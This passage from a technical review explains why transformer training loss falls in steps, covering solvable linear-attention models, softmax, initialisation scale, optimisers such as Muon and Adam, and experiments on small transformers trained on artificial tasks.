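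The loss does not reach zero, even though the examples contain no noise and 31 of them are more than enough to determine four unknown numbers. Least-squares regression would get every answer right by inverting the covariance of the inputs in each prompt. The trained layer instead applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it is only right on average. With $N = 31$, it removes about 90% of the strongest direction's share of the initial loss and 74% of the weakest's.

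While a head is still small, its equation reduces to $\tau\,dv/dt = \lambda^2 v^2$. The length of the plateau before direction $m+1$ is then approximately

$$t_{m+1} - t_m \approx \frac{\tau}{\lambda_{m+1}^2\, v_{m+1}(t_m)}$$

where $t_m$ is the time at which the previous drop ended. If every head began its plateau at the same size, the four plateaus would have lengths in the ratio 6.25 : 11.1 : 25 : 100. The last would be 16 times as long as the first and would end in the smallest drop.

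But $v_{m+1}(t_m)$ is the size of the next head when its plateau begins, and that head may have grown since initialisation. Suppose all four heads start at size $v_0$ and each already points along its own eigenvector. They then become large at times 6.25, 11.1, 25 and 100, in units of $\tau/v_0$, so the ratio holds for the times of the drops. But the plateaus last 6.25, 4.9, 13.9 and 75, so the second is shorter than the first.

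With random initial weights, the exact lengths differ from run to run. The size of the next head depends on its own starting point and on all the training before it, so the uncertainty builds up. Zhang and colleagues say this is why later drops vary more between seeds in their simulations.

The length of the initial plateau depends much more strongly on the initial weights than it does with merged weights. The formula gives a plateau of 625τ for a first head of size 0.01 and 6,250τ for one of size 0.001. A tenfold reduction in size thus makes the plateau ten times longer, whereas with merged weights it adds about 12τ.

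Language models learn from every position in a text, so Zhang and colleagues also trained their layers to predict the answer after each number of examples up to 31. The formula for the plateaus stays the same except that the average of $1/N$ over all these lengths replaces $1/N$. This average is 0.13, as if each prompt had fewer than eight examples, and the plateaus are now at 1.00, 0.73, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.38. The loss still falls in steps, but they are smaller because it now includes many prompts with too few examples to reveal the rule. In larger simulations with 32 and 64 input dimensions, the curves were noisier but had a similar shape.

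### What the half-trained model computes

At the plateau after the $m$-th drop, the layer computes

$$\hat{y} \approx \sum_{d=1}^{m} (w \cdot e_d)(e_d \cdot x_q)$$

for long contexts. Statisticians know this method as *principal component regression*. The principal components of a dataset are the directions in which it varies most. Instead of estimating how the answer depends on all $D$ of them, one estimates it for the strongest few and treats the rest as irrelevant. With the heights and weights from before, a model on its second plateau would take account of how big a person is and ignore their build.

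Suppose that in some prompt the four directions contribute 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5 to the correct answer, which is therefore 1. The layer answers 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 on successive plateaus, and 1 after the last drop. It happens to be right after the first drop, but is off by 0.5 on each of the next two plateaus. The average error over many prompts falls at every drop, but the error on a single prompt can rise.

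Training stores the directions $e_d$ of the principal components, and the corrections for their eigenvalues, in the layer's weights. The prompt supplies only the coefficients $w \cdot e_d$. On a plateau, the layer can solve a new regression problem if the rule depends mostly on directions it has already learned. If the rule depends only on the weakest direction, the layer stays at chance until the last drop in the loss, even though most of the decrease in average loss happened much earlier. A test of such problems would show a sudden new ability late in training.

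### Heads that can hold several directions

Heads with a rank $R$ above one have $R$ pairs of key and query vectors that share a single value weight. The fixed points are the same $2^D$ functions as before, but many of the plateaus disappear. Zhang and colleagues tested this with $D = 8$. With $R = 1$, the loss had plateaus after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 learned directions. With $R = 2$, clear plateaus remained only after 0, 2, 4 and 6, and with $R = 4$ only after 0 and 4. They describe these as the values where $m$, the number of learned directions, divides $R$, but the plateaus fall where $m$ is a multiple of $R$.

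A plateau is long when a new head has to start learning, because its value weight, key and query are all tiny and each slows the growth of the other two. Once the head has learned one direction, its value weight is large. A second key-query pair in the same head then follows $\tau\,dk/dt = v\lambda^2 q$ with $v$ roughly constant, and the same equation holds with $k$ and $q$ exchanged. This pair grows exponentially from the start. It takes about $3.5\tau/\lambda^2$ to grow from 0.01 to 1 if $v = 1.3$, while a new head would take about $100\tau/\lambda^2$. The layer therefore learns directions in quick succession until one head is full, and stalls only when a new head has to start learning.

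This matters for real transformers, whose heads usually have high rank. The original transformer of 2017 had eight heads of rank 64 per layer and vectors of length 512. By the same rule, such a layer would learn 512 directions with at most eight long plateaus. Each drop in the loss would include dozens of components, and the loss curve alone would not show the order in which the layer learned them.

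### What later solvable models change

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, obtained a staircase from a single head with merged key-query weights, rather than the single drop described above. Their task is different because each answer is a vector rather than a number, so the head has a full matrix of output weights and can use a separate weight for each direction. If the weights start out aligned with the eigenvectors of the inputs, each direction follows its own S-shaped curve with an exact formula. The time to learn a direction scales as $\frac{1}{\lambda^2} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ for initial size $\varepsilon$, apart from a small correction inside the logarithm. The factor $1/\lambda^2$ is the same as for separate rank-one heads, but the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is logarithmic because only two weights multiply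 instead of three.

Whether there is one drop or many therefore depends on if a new component has to build up its own product of small weights or can use weights that have already grown. Merging the key and query weights doesn't decide this. The model of Mainali and Teixeira also shows that a staircase doesn't need several heads.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models training on two families of regression problems. The inputs vary equally in all directions, but the rules make some directions matter in both families and others in only one. The shared directions receive twice the training signal, so a linear-attention head with separate key and query matrices learns them first. It then learns the others quickly because its value weight has already grown, as in heads of higher rank. For initial weights of size $\alpha$, the time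 to learn the shared directions scales as $1/\alpha$, while the additional time to learn the others scales only as $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

The mixture shortens the main wait by at most about 17% compared with a single family that covers the same directions equally. The reduction is largest when about a sixth of the directions are shared. The calculation depends on an approximate relation between the two groups of weights, though it fits the simulated equations well. It is useful here mainly because it broadens the idea of strength to include components that many tasks use, as well as those along which the inputs vary a lot.

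All the results so far assume an unlimited supply of training prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) drops this assumption but simplifies the model further, training only one matrix and holding the value weights fixed. Like the linear network with a single weight matrix, this model has no saddles where training can stall. With inputs of 10 numbers and 100 training prompts, the loss on new prompts falls steadily. With only 10 training prompts, the training loss goes almost to zero while the loss on new prompts rises, because the model has memorised its few examples. A falling training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is learning a general method.

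Memorisation can also mix with in-context learning when data are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues used the same rule $w$ in a fixed share of the training sequences and new rules in the rest. Their merged model also memorised the repeated rule, and the larger that rule's share, the lower the training loss right after the first drop. Text contains much that is worth memorising, so a drop in a language model's loss need not reflect in-context learning.

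### Five predictions

The model with separate key and query weights gives five predictions for other networks, provided the initial weights are small and the components differ enough in strength.

1. Plateaus separate the drops. A smooth curve would count against this only if one could rule out that many small steps had blurred together.

2. The data fix the order, whatever the seed. Runs with different seeds can learn a component at different times, but they learn strong components before weak ones. Exact ties are an exception. With eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, Zhang and colleagues found that the initial weights alone decide how long the layer waits between two equally strong directions, and some seeds skip that plateau.

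3. Each drop recruits one head. The head's key, query and value weights grow together while the other heads barely change. A head of rank $R$ can take on up to $R$ components, so this predicts one head per long plateau, not one per component.

4. Timing follows from component strength and initialisation scale. For rank-one heads, halving a component's strength makes the wait four times as long, and halving the initial weights doubles it. Later drops should also vary more between seeds than early ones.

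5. Stopping early leaves a simpler working solution. Between drops, the network computes something complete that works on new prompts but takes fewer components into account. A network that instead produced a noisy version of its final answers, or only recalled its training examples, would not fit this prediction.

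## Do the steps survive softmax, ordinary initialisation and other optimisers?

The five predictions come from a model without softmax that starts from tiny weights and trains by plain gradient descent. Language models differ on all three points. Researchers have mostly changed one condition at a time, so we can see which conditions the steps depend on.

### Softmax attention

While the attention scores are small, softmax changes little. For $n$ tokens with scores $s_j$ near zero, the attention on token $j$ is

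$$a_j \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_j - \bar{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. Apart from the constant share and the subtracted average, this is linear attention. With three tokens and scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, the approximation gives the first token 35.56% of the attention, and the exact share is 35.59%. With scores of 5, 0 and 0 it gives an impossible 144% instead of 99%. A softmax layer with small weights should therefore start training much like a linear one and depart from it as its heads grow.

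In their 2025 paper on linear attention, Zhang and colleagues added softmax to both versions of their model and left the regression task unchanged. With merged key-query weights, the loss still fell in a single drop. With separate rank-one weights, it still fell in several drops, but with phases of much slower learning between them instead of clean plateaus. Each result appeared in six runs from different initial weights. Zhang and colleagues have no derivation for softmax, so the evidence here is a simulation with four input directions.

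There are proofs for softmax under stronger assumptions. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contain several independent regression problems, or tasks. They proved that training goes through three phases. In the warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialise in one task. In a short emergence phase, the loss falls suddenly and each head becomes specialised in that task. In the convergence phase, the weights approach a limit where the output for each task comes almost entirely from one head.

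This supports the idea that heads specialise in one component each, but it doesn't give a staircase. In an illustration with three heads and three equally strong tasks, the three phases happen only once, and all the heads specialise at about the same time. The proof assumes unlimited data, at least as many heads as tasks, and key weights that start out equal to the query weights. It also assumes that the initial weights already line up with the directions that separate the tasks, so the heads don't have to learn these directions from a random start.

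### Attention that focuses and then spreads out

Repeated stages do appear in the analysis by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, of a one-layer softmax transformer that also learns its token vectors and output weights. Its training sequences come from a simple random process. With probability $\lambda$ the next token repeats the current one, and otherwise it comes from a fixed table of token frequencies. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and one token has a frequency of 75%, that token follows itself 87.5% of the time. One cycle of training has four stages:

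1. The token vectors and output weights line up along a single direction, which depends on the token frequencies. The attention weights stay tiny because their gradient vanishes at the origin.

2. The model comes close to a second saddle, where it predicts the overall token frequencies whatever the current token is. Here only the attention weights can grow. They do so exponentially, and every token attends more and more to the most frequent one. This is the *focus*.

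3. The growing attention changes the token vectors. The vector of the most frequent token and those of the rest move in opposite directions, which weakens the focus. This is the *dilution*.

4. All token vectors still lie on one line, so the model can separate the most frequent token from the rest but can't tell the others apart. If these were all equally frequent, training could stall here. A small difference $\delta$ between their frequencies opens an escape route along which the weights grow at a rate proportional to $\delta$.

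In a simulation with token frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, attention to the first token rose between steps 350 and 550, and then the rarer tokens turned away from it. The cycle later repeated for the second token. This order matches the prediction that strong components come first, if strength here means frequency. The solution at the second saddle is also simple and complete, since predicting token frequencies is the best a model can do without using the current token. But this transformer has only one head, so later steps don't need a new head and can also start from new directions in the token vectors.

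The proofs cover the stages of one cycle, and the evidence that the cycle repeats comes from simulations. The proofs assume tiny initial weights, infinitely small updates, unlimited data and very long contexts, and they leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers. The analysis of the escape in stage 4 covers only three tokens.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also trained the same small architecture on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Attention first went to frequent tokens such as "the" and whitespace and later moved away from them. In one WikiText sequence, attention from the word "continue" concentrated on whitespace, spread out again, then settled on "continue" itself. The researchers tracked only six tokens per dataset. The results are evidence that the mechanism changed in steps on real text, but they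 don't show that the loss fell in steps.

### A jump over the amount of data

In one theory, softmax and linear attention differ qualitatively. The theory uses "phase transition" in its strict physical sense. In a *first-order* transition, a system jumps between two distinct states, as when water freezes. In a *second-order* transition, a quantity starts to grow from zero at a sharp point but without a jump, as the magnetisation of iron does when it cools. A gradual change without such a point is a *crossover*.

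Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a single attention head that must output the previous token at every position. An induction head needs this copying as its first step. They calculated how probable each attention pattern is given the training data, rather than following gradient descent. This probability, the Bayesian *posterior*, depends mainly on two numbers, which measure how strongly the head attends to all tokens equally and how strongly it attends to the previous one.

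With softmax, equal attention is the most probable pattern for small training sets. At about 300 training sequences, a second pattern with more copying becomes just as probable. Beyond that number, the most probable pattern jumps to the second one in a first-order transition, and the loss drops. A linear head does not use the context when trained on 20 sequences, and by 100 it has passed through a second-order transition to equal attention. The copying pattern then emerges in a gradual crossover as the loss slowly falls.

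Lavie and colleagues plot loss against the number of training sequences, not training time. Each point on their curve comes from a separate network that has finished training, so the curve, like the plots of emergence over model size, doesn't show how quickly any one network formed its copying pattern. The theory determines which pattern the data favour, but not whether an optimiser will reach it. Lavie and colleagues did find the transition in networks trained with the optimiser Adam, so training can reach the favoured patterns in this case.

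The jump doesn't necessarily imply a step over training time. A language model sees more text as it trains, but halfway through a run it has usually not learned everything that the text so far could teach it. The two theories also differ on whether it matters if the key and query weights are merged or separate. The two forms are equivalent for the posterior over attention patterns if the token vectors are much longer than the sequences, but for gradient descent on linear attention, the choice between them can determine whether the loss drops once or several times.

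### Larger initial weights

Zhang and colleagues also varied the initialisation scale in linear attention, from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1 with merged weights and from 0.02 to 0.8 with separate ones. Larger initial weights shortened every plateau. At the largest scales the plateaus disappeared, and the loss curve had the exponential shape typical of the kernel regime. At intermediate scales the curve was a mixture of exponential and S-shaped.

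According to Zhang and colleagues, practical initialisations often lie in between, and such mixed curves are common, for example when induction heads form in language models. This fits the idea that language models learn partly as the theory describes, but it is weak evidence because a mixture of two shapes can resemble many curves.

It is also hard to tell from the size of individual weights alone whether an initialisation is small. A random $n \times n$ matrix with entries of typical size $\sigma$ can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, this is roughly 0.08 for $n = 4$ and 1.28 for $n = 1{,}024$. Weights of the same typical size can therefore start a toy model close to a saddle but a large transformer far from one.

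*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find sequential learning in transformers with ordinary initialisation. Its theorem applies to transformers that keep the softmax but whose key, query, value and output matrices are diagonal and are the only weights trained. If the initial weights have a small size $\alpha$, training goes through stages whose length grows as $\ln(1/\alpha)$. In each stage, the rank of one product of weight matrices, either key-query or value-output, rises by at most one. The proof needs further assumptions about the path of training, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked in experiments. In a toy task with one head, the steps were already visible at $\alpha = 0.01$.

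They then trained vision and language transformers without these restrictions. Ordinary random weight matrices already have full rank, so they subtracted the initial weights and measured the rank of the change, or how many directions it spans. This rank grew gradually during training, more clearly on the large image collection ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10. The theory predicts this growth, but it could also happen in the kernel regime, so it doesn't establish that there were plateaus.

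### Why Muon learns components together

The optimiser can remove the steps even when the initial weights are tiny. Muon is a newer alternative to Adam, dating from 2024. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4 as one language model trained with it.

The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, and it can be written as $G = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains their strengths. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to $G$, so a direction with three times the strength gets three times the update. Muon is designed to use $UV^\top$ instead, which gives every direction an update of the same size. This scales even the tiny gradient near a saddle up to full size, so training does not stay there for long.

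In the two-weight network with product $u = ab$, if $a = b$ and both grow at a constant speed of 1, a component of strength $s$ takes a time of $\sqrt{s} - \sqrt{u_0}$ to learn. For strengths 3 and 1 and a start value $u_0$ of 0.001, the times are 1.70 and 0.97. The weaker component finishes first, whereas under gradient descent the stronger one does. Reducing the start value to $10^{-6}$ only changes the times to 1.73 and 1.00. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found the same reversed order for the general problem of approximating a matrix by a product of two others.

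Dragutinović and colleagues extended the analysis to linear attention with separate rank-one heads. Under a simplified Muon, all heads grow together at a constant speed. Since a head's contribution $v^3$ has to reach about $1/\lambda$, the time to learn an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, compared with $\lambda^{-2}$ for gradient descent with heads of equal initial size. Relative to the strongest direction, the times are:

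| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.59 |

The strong directions still finish slightly earlier, but learning no longer happens in distinct steps. The proof assumes as many heads as directions, initial weights that already line up with the eigenvectors, and exact equalisation without momentum (a running average of past gradients, which Muon uses in practice).

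The full Muon showed a similar difference in a small two-layer transformer with two softmax heads per layer. The model learned to continue sequences that count round a circle of eight numbers in fixed jumps. Training included jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, the model handled the unseen jump of −2 nearly as well as the jump of 2. With Muon, it did badly on −2. The SGD model relied on one head more than the other, while the Muon model used both more equally. Learning in sequence may therefore help a network find structure that several cases share, though this experiment used only one artificial task.

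### How noise can bring the order back

These calculations use the exact gradient over all the data, but in practice each update uses a small batch. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed that the resulting noise can restore the sequential order of learning under Muon.

For a single direction, equalising the update means keeping the sign of the gradient and discarding its size. Suppose two directions have gradients of 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noise often flips the sign, but less often for the larger gradient. The average updates are 0.24 and 0.08, almost exactly in the original ratio of 3 to 1. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the averages are 1.00 and 0.95, and the difference nearly disappears. In general, the average sign is

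$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(g + \xi)\right] = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{g}{\sigma} \quad \text{for } g \ll \sigma$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\xi$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The same argument works for many other symmetric noise distributions, including some with infinite variance.

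In a two-layer linear network, a component of strength $s$ then follows $du/dt = \sqrt{u}\,(s - u)$ after a rescaling of time. With strengths 3 and 1 and a start value of 0.001, the components are half learned at times 1.00 and 1.70. The stronger one is still learned first, but the weaker one is already 10% learned at time 0.59, so the two rises overlap with no plateau between them. Jacobs and Burkholz also note that these equations lack the pronounced delays they saw in small-batch simulations. They suggest that the reason may be their noise model, which treats all directions alike, whereas real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Adding layers separates the components further. In the limit of infinite depth, the equation becomes $du/dt = u(s - u)$, the same as for a two-layer network under gradient descent, apart from the unit of time.

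Their simulations of matrix reconstruction showed parallel learning with full batches and sequential learning with small ones, with or without momentum. But small batches don't always bring back SGD's behaviour. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a classifier in batches on images of handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel that also revealed the answer. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel early, while the one trained with SGD used only the digit's shape for much longer. Whether the noise from small batches is enough to bring back SGD's behaviour depends on its size relative to the gradient, which differs between tasks and changes during training.

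Jacobs and Burkholz also measured *effective rank* in larger models. This is roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially. For DeiT-small, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches led to a lower effective rank at the end of training. The effective rank of the product of query and key weights rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. They also trained a language model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens of web text. The sum of all its effective ranks rose from 42,928 to 43,182 when the batch was four times as large, and to only 43,048 when they also scaled up the learning rate. These increases of 0.6% and 0.3% are very small, though larger than the stated uncertainty. None of these measurements shows in what order the models learned anything, or whether the loss fell in steps. One would expect a lower final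 rank if small batches favour strong components, but it could have other causes.

### Adam and sharpness-aware minimisation

Adam, long the default optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Its effect on sequential learning is much harder to predict than Muon's, because a component in a real weight matrix is spread over many weights, and equalising the updates of single weights doesn't equalise those of components. The two-weight network does suggest that Adam would shorten plateaus too. Without its running averages, Adam would use only the sign of each gradient, so the Muon calculation for that network would apply unchanged.

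*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks that classify points from several clusters. It proves that gradient descent finds a linear rule, while Adam finds a nonlinear one that is closer to the best possible rule. Adam thus weakens the preference for simple solutions, at least in this case. But the result only covers the solutions reached at the end of training, in networks without attention, so it doesn't settle whether linear attention still learns in steps when trained with Adam.

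Another optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), still produces a staircase but changes the spacing of its steps. At every update, SAM takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed SAM in linear attention with separate rank-one heads. For small uphill steps, the saddles are in the same places as under gradient descent, but the drops are spaced more evenly. Gangavarapu and colleagues got a similar effect from plain gradient descent by including more examples of the components that the model learns late.

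### Which conditions hold in ordinary training

Ordinary language models meet two of the theory's conditions for a clear order of learning. They have separate key and query weights, and the components of text differ greatly in strength, if only because some words are thousands of times as common as others. Softmax seems to be a minor obstacle, at least in one-layer models. The theory also assumes small initial weights, a condition these models meet only partly at best, and plain gradient descent, which isn't used to train them. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know how to train large models with SGD, because the training becomes unstable.

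Of the five predictions, the order from strong to weak holds up best under these differences. It can survive larger initial weights, and under Muon, batch noise can restore it even where the plateaus don't return. The timing formulas are the most fragile because they require tiny weights and updates proportional to the gradient.

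## Do small transformers trained on artificial tasks learn as predicted?

Nobody has a complete list of the components a language model could learn from ordinary text, or of their strengths. In an artificial task, researchers can choose both, then check in what order a transformer learns the components and what it computes on each plateau. These transformers are small, but they usually include most of the parts that the solvable models leave out, and researchers often train them with Adam or AdamW instead of plain gradient descent.

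### Do heads specialise one at a time?

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, designed a task in which the next token depends on the previous twelve. These form three blocks of four positions each. The rule averages the token vectors in each block, multiplies each average by a fixed matrix, and turns the sum into probabilities for the next token:

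$$p(x_t) = \text{softmax}\left(A_1 \bar{x}_1 + A_2 \bar{x}_2 + A_3 \bar{x}_3\right)$$

Each block is a component, and the size of its matrix is the component's strength. $A_1$ is 1.7 times as large as $A_2$, which is 1.7 times as large as $A_3$. The transformer had one layer and about 0.3 million weights. It had three softmax heads, so it could give each block its own head. It trained on 9,000 sequences for 2,000 steps.

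At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest block. By step 300, one had moved to the second block while the other two stayed on the strongest. By step 1,000, each head attended mainly to a different block. The transformer learned the blocks from strong to weak, as predicted, but the first stage involved all three heads, not just one.

This differs from linear attention, where one head grows while the others stay tiny, probably because a softmax head whose scores are all zero still attends equally to every token, so its value weights can start growing immediately. In a simplified regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues show that the value weights of all heads initially grow at the same rate. Heads that start out nearly identical therefore stay that way for a while, and each contributes about a third of the model's fit to the strongest component. The small differences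 between them grow at most exponentially, and eventually one head diverges from the others.

The other heads have to adjust when this happens. Suppose the departing head has already learned the second component in its value weights but still gives 20% of its attention to the strongest position. It then adds an unwanted term to the output, the second component applied to the wrong token at 20% of full strength. The two remaining heads each learn the same term at −10% of full strength, so together they cancel it. The correction fades as the rest of the departing head's attention moves away. Yüksel and colleagues also found these temporary negative weights in a stripped-down transformer, so their equations capture more than the existence of stages.

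They also started the stripped-down transformer with attention weights of exactly zero. Its heads then remained identical and it learned only the strongest component, as expected if identical units receive identical gradients. With small random weights it learned all three components, and it learned more slowly when those weights were smaller. The theory predicts this slowdown, but they did not test whether halving the initial weights doubles the wait.

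The gaps between strengths also affected how distinct the stages were. There were three distinct stages when each matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, but they were harder to tell apart at a ratio of 1.3. When the matrices were equally large, the transformer learned one component first and then the other two together, and its random initialization determined which came first.

In the main experiment, the strongest block was also the nearest, so distance could have determined the learning order. Yüksel and colleagues therefore made the farthest block the strongest. The transformer still learned in order of strength, and the stages were even easier to see. The stages also appeared with SGD instead of AdamW, and when every batch consisted of new sequences. However, Yüksel and colleagues list only one seed, 0, so these experiments do not show how much the timing depends on chance.

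To find out what the transformer computed between stages, they trained others that could see only the last four or eight tokens. The full transformer's predictions first came close to those of the four-token model, then the eight-token model, and finally a model that saw all twelve. This is good evidence for the prediction that stopping early leaves a simpler working solution. A shortage of data can have a similar effect. With only 600 training sequences, the transformer attended mostly to the two strongest blocks and little to the third.

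### Skills that build on one another

The three blocks are independent, so a transformer could in principle learn any of them first. But many skills depend on one another, as in the task from *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). Each training sequence contains 200 facts such as "kb=i", meaning that combining k with b gives i. The letters stand for elements of mathematical groups, such as the hours on a clock. Their meanings change between sequences, so the model must work out each answer from the other facts in the sequence.

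The main model had four layers with eight heads each, or about 50 million weights. Todd and colleagues tested its checkpoints on sets of questions that each called for a particular skill. They found this order:

1. The model predicts the punctuation, "=" and ",". This causes the first sharp drop in the loss.

2. It learns which letters belong to the same group and spreads its probability almost evenly over them. This is called *closure*, because combining two elements of a group always gives another element of that group. At about the same time, the model begins to favour the two letters in the question. This alone gets it about half the answers right when one of the letters is the *identity*, the element that leaves every other element unchanged.

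3. It finds an earlier copy of the same fact and repeats the answer, which causes another sharp drop. It then learns to use the reversed fact too, answering "kb=" from "bk=i".

4. It learns to recognise the identity and, in parallel, to rule out answers. If "kb=i" is in the sequence, then k combined with any letter other than b cannot give i. Both skills improve more gradually than copying.

5. Last, it begins to chain several facts together, using the associative law. It never masters this, and in sequences of 50 facts it gets only 60% of such questions right.

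The order roughly follows how useful the skills are. Punctuation makes up two of every five tokens. Averaged over contexts of different lengths, a model can answer 68% of the questions in the training data by copying an earlier fact. Using reversed facts adds 12%, and each remaining skill adds between 3% and 4%. But the order could also arise because some skills build on others. For example, a model needs to know which letters are candidates before it can find an answer by elimination. The theory's components do not depend on one another like this, so the sequence is weaker evidence for the theory's account of order than the three-block experiment is.

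Todd and colleagues saw the same sequence of stages in several runs with different seeds, even though the runs usually took between 30,000 and 75,000 training steps to converge. They also varied the number of layers from 2 to 10 and heads per layer from 2 to 8. The loss fell in steps each time, and larger models generally had shorter plateaus.

Some narrow models seem to have stopped partway through the sequence. With vectors of length 256 instead of 1,024, the best checkpoint scored 100% on copying and 98% on closure, but only 61% on questions that copying could not answer. With vectors of length 128, the best checkpoint scored 52% on closure and 9% on copying. Scores for chaining facts were the least regular, ranging from 52% to 88% among the configurations that scored above 93% on questions that copying could not answer.

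To find the heads behind copying, Todd and colleagues took a head's output from a sequence where copying works and inserted it into one where it doesn't. For one head in the last layer, this raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copies from reversed facts, and it helps with identity questions by suppressing the identity letter. This fits the idea that one head of high rank can take on several components. Elimination, however, uses several heads. All these tests were on the finished model, so they don't show which heads changed at each drop or whether each drop recruited only one.

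The copying head also follows a rule that is simpler than the task requires. In some groups, the order of the two elements matters, so the answer to "bk=" may be wrong for "kb=", but the head copies it anyway. On questions of this type from these groups, the letter the head favoured most was correct only 32.5% of the time.

### What happens during a plateau

A model can change a lot while its loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied one such plateau in a transformer with a single layer and a single head of linear attention, followed by an ordinary two-layer network. They trained it with Adam on 256 new sequences per step. The input is a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The model has to repeat the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For a list that begins 5, 9, 14, the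 correct output begins 5, 14, 6.

During the plateau, the model already gets the first number right, which only requires copying. Most of the other outputs are wrong and repetitive. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of neighbouring outputs are equal. The internal vectors from which the model predicts these outputs also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. Neither pattern exists at the start of training, so gradient descent produces both.

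The repeated output may be a simple solution of the kind that the theory predicts, in which the model ignores whatever it can't yet use. A model that hasn't learned which numbers to add is right most often if it outputs 0, which is correct in 6.25% of cases, compared with 5.86% for each of the other values. Gopalani and Hu always took the most probable token as the output, so even such a small difference in probability would produce the same token at every position.

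Models trained on other tasks also learned partial solutions during the plateau. A model that added numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the answer, which can only be 0 or 1. A model that had to rearrange a list first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. These early solutions work on new inputs, as the theory predicts, but they cover only part of the answer.

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that goes to the relevant input numbers. It rises gradually over training, from almost zero to nearly 0.8. The rise is already noticeable between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely falls, and the sudden drop in loss comes later. If we take the attention pattern to be the mechanism, this is, in the terms used here, a loss step without a mechanism step.

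They then changed the attention during training to test whether it controls the length of the plateau. When they multiplied attention to the relevant numbers by 10 from the start, the model learned faster and its internal vectors became less alike, with a peak similarity of about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer.

In another test, they copied parts of a trained model into a new one, kept those parts fixed, and trained the rest from scratch. When they copied the attention weights and token vectors, the new model learned much faster and had no significant plateau. When they copied only the token vectors and output layer, or only the two-layer network, the long plateau returned. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the shape of a loss curve, and they show that the plateau in this task lasts mainly because the model's attention has not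 yet learned to find the right tokens.

Gopalani and Hu don't report how many seeds they used, but they found similar plateaus in models with more layers or heads, with softmax attention, and with SGD. The plateau was longer with softmax than without it. Their main experiments show that Adam doesn't necessarily remove plateaus.

The loss fell without a noticeable plateau when the task was to repeat the first number 16 times. This supports Gopalani and Hu's suggestion that transformers first produce repetitive output because it is easy to learn.

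They looked for the same signs in real language models by giving 100 school-level science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Before training, the final internal vectors for the eight tokens each model generated had an average similarity of 0.4 to 0.65. This similarity rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

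So language models go through a similar repetitive phase very early in training. But Gopalani and Hu did not link this phase to a plateau in the models' loss, and they did not change the models' attention. A language model that has only learned which tokens are common would also repeat itself, so the repetition does not show what later ends the plateaus.

### Adding a component or replacing the whole solution

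In the experiments so far, transformers mostly kept what they had learned and added to it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where an early solution later disappears. The model was a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, trained on in-context linear regression, the task for which Zhang and colleagues worked out the theory of linear attention. Each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples with inputs of eight numbers. Because the inputs varied equally in all eight directions, the theory doesn't predict an order in which the directions are learned.

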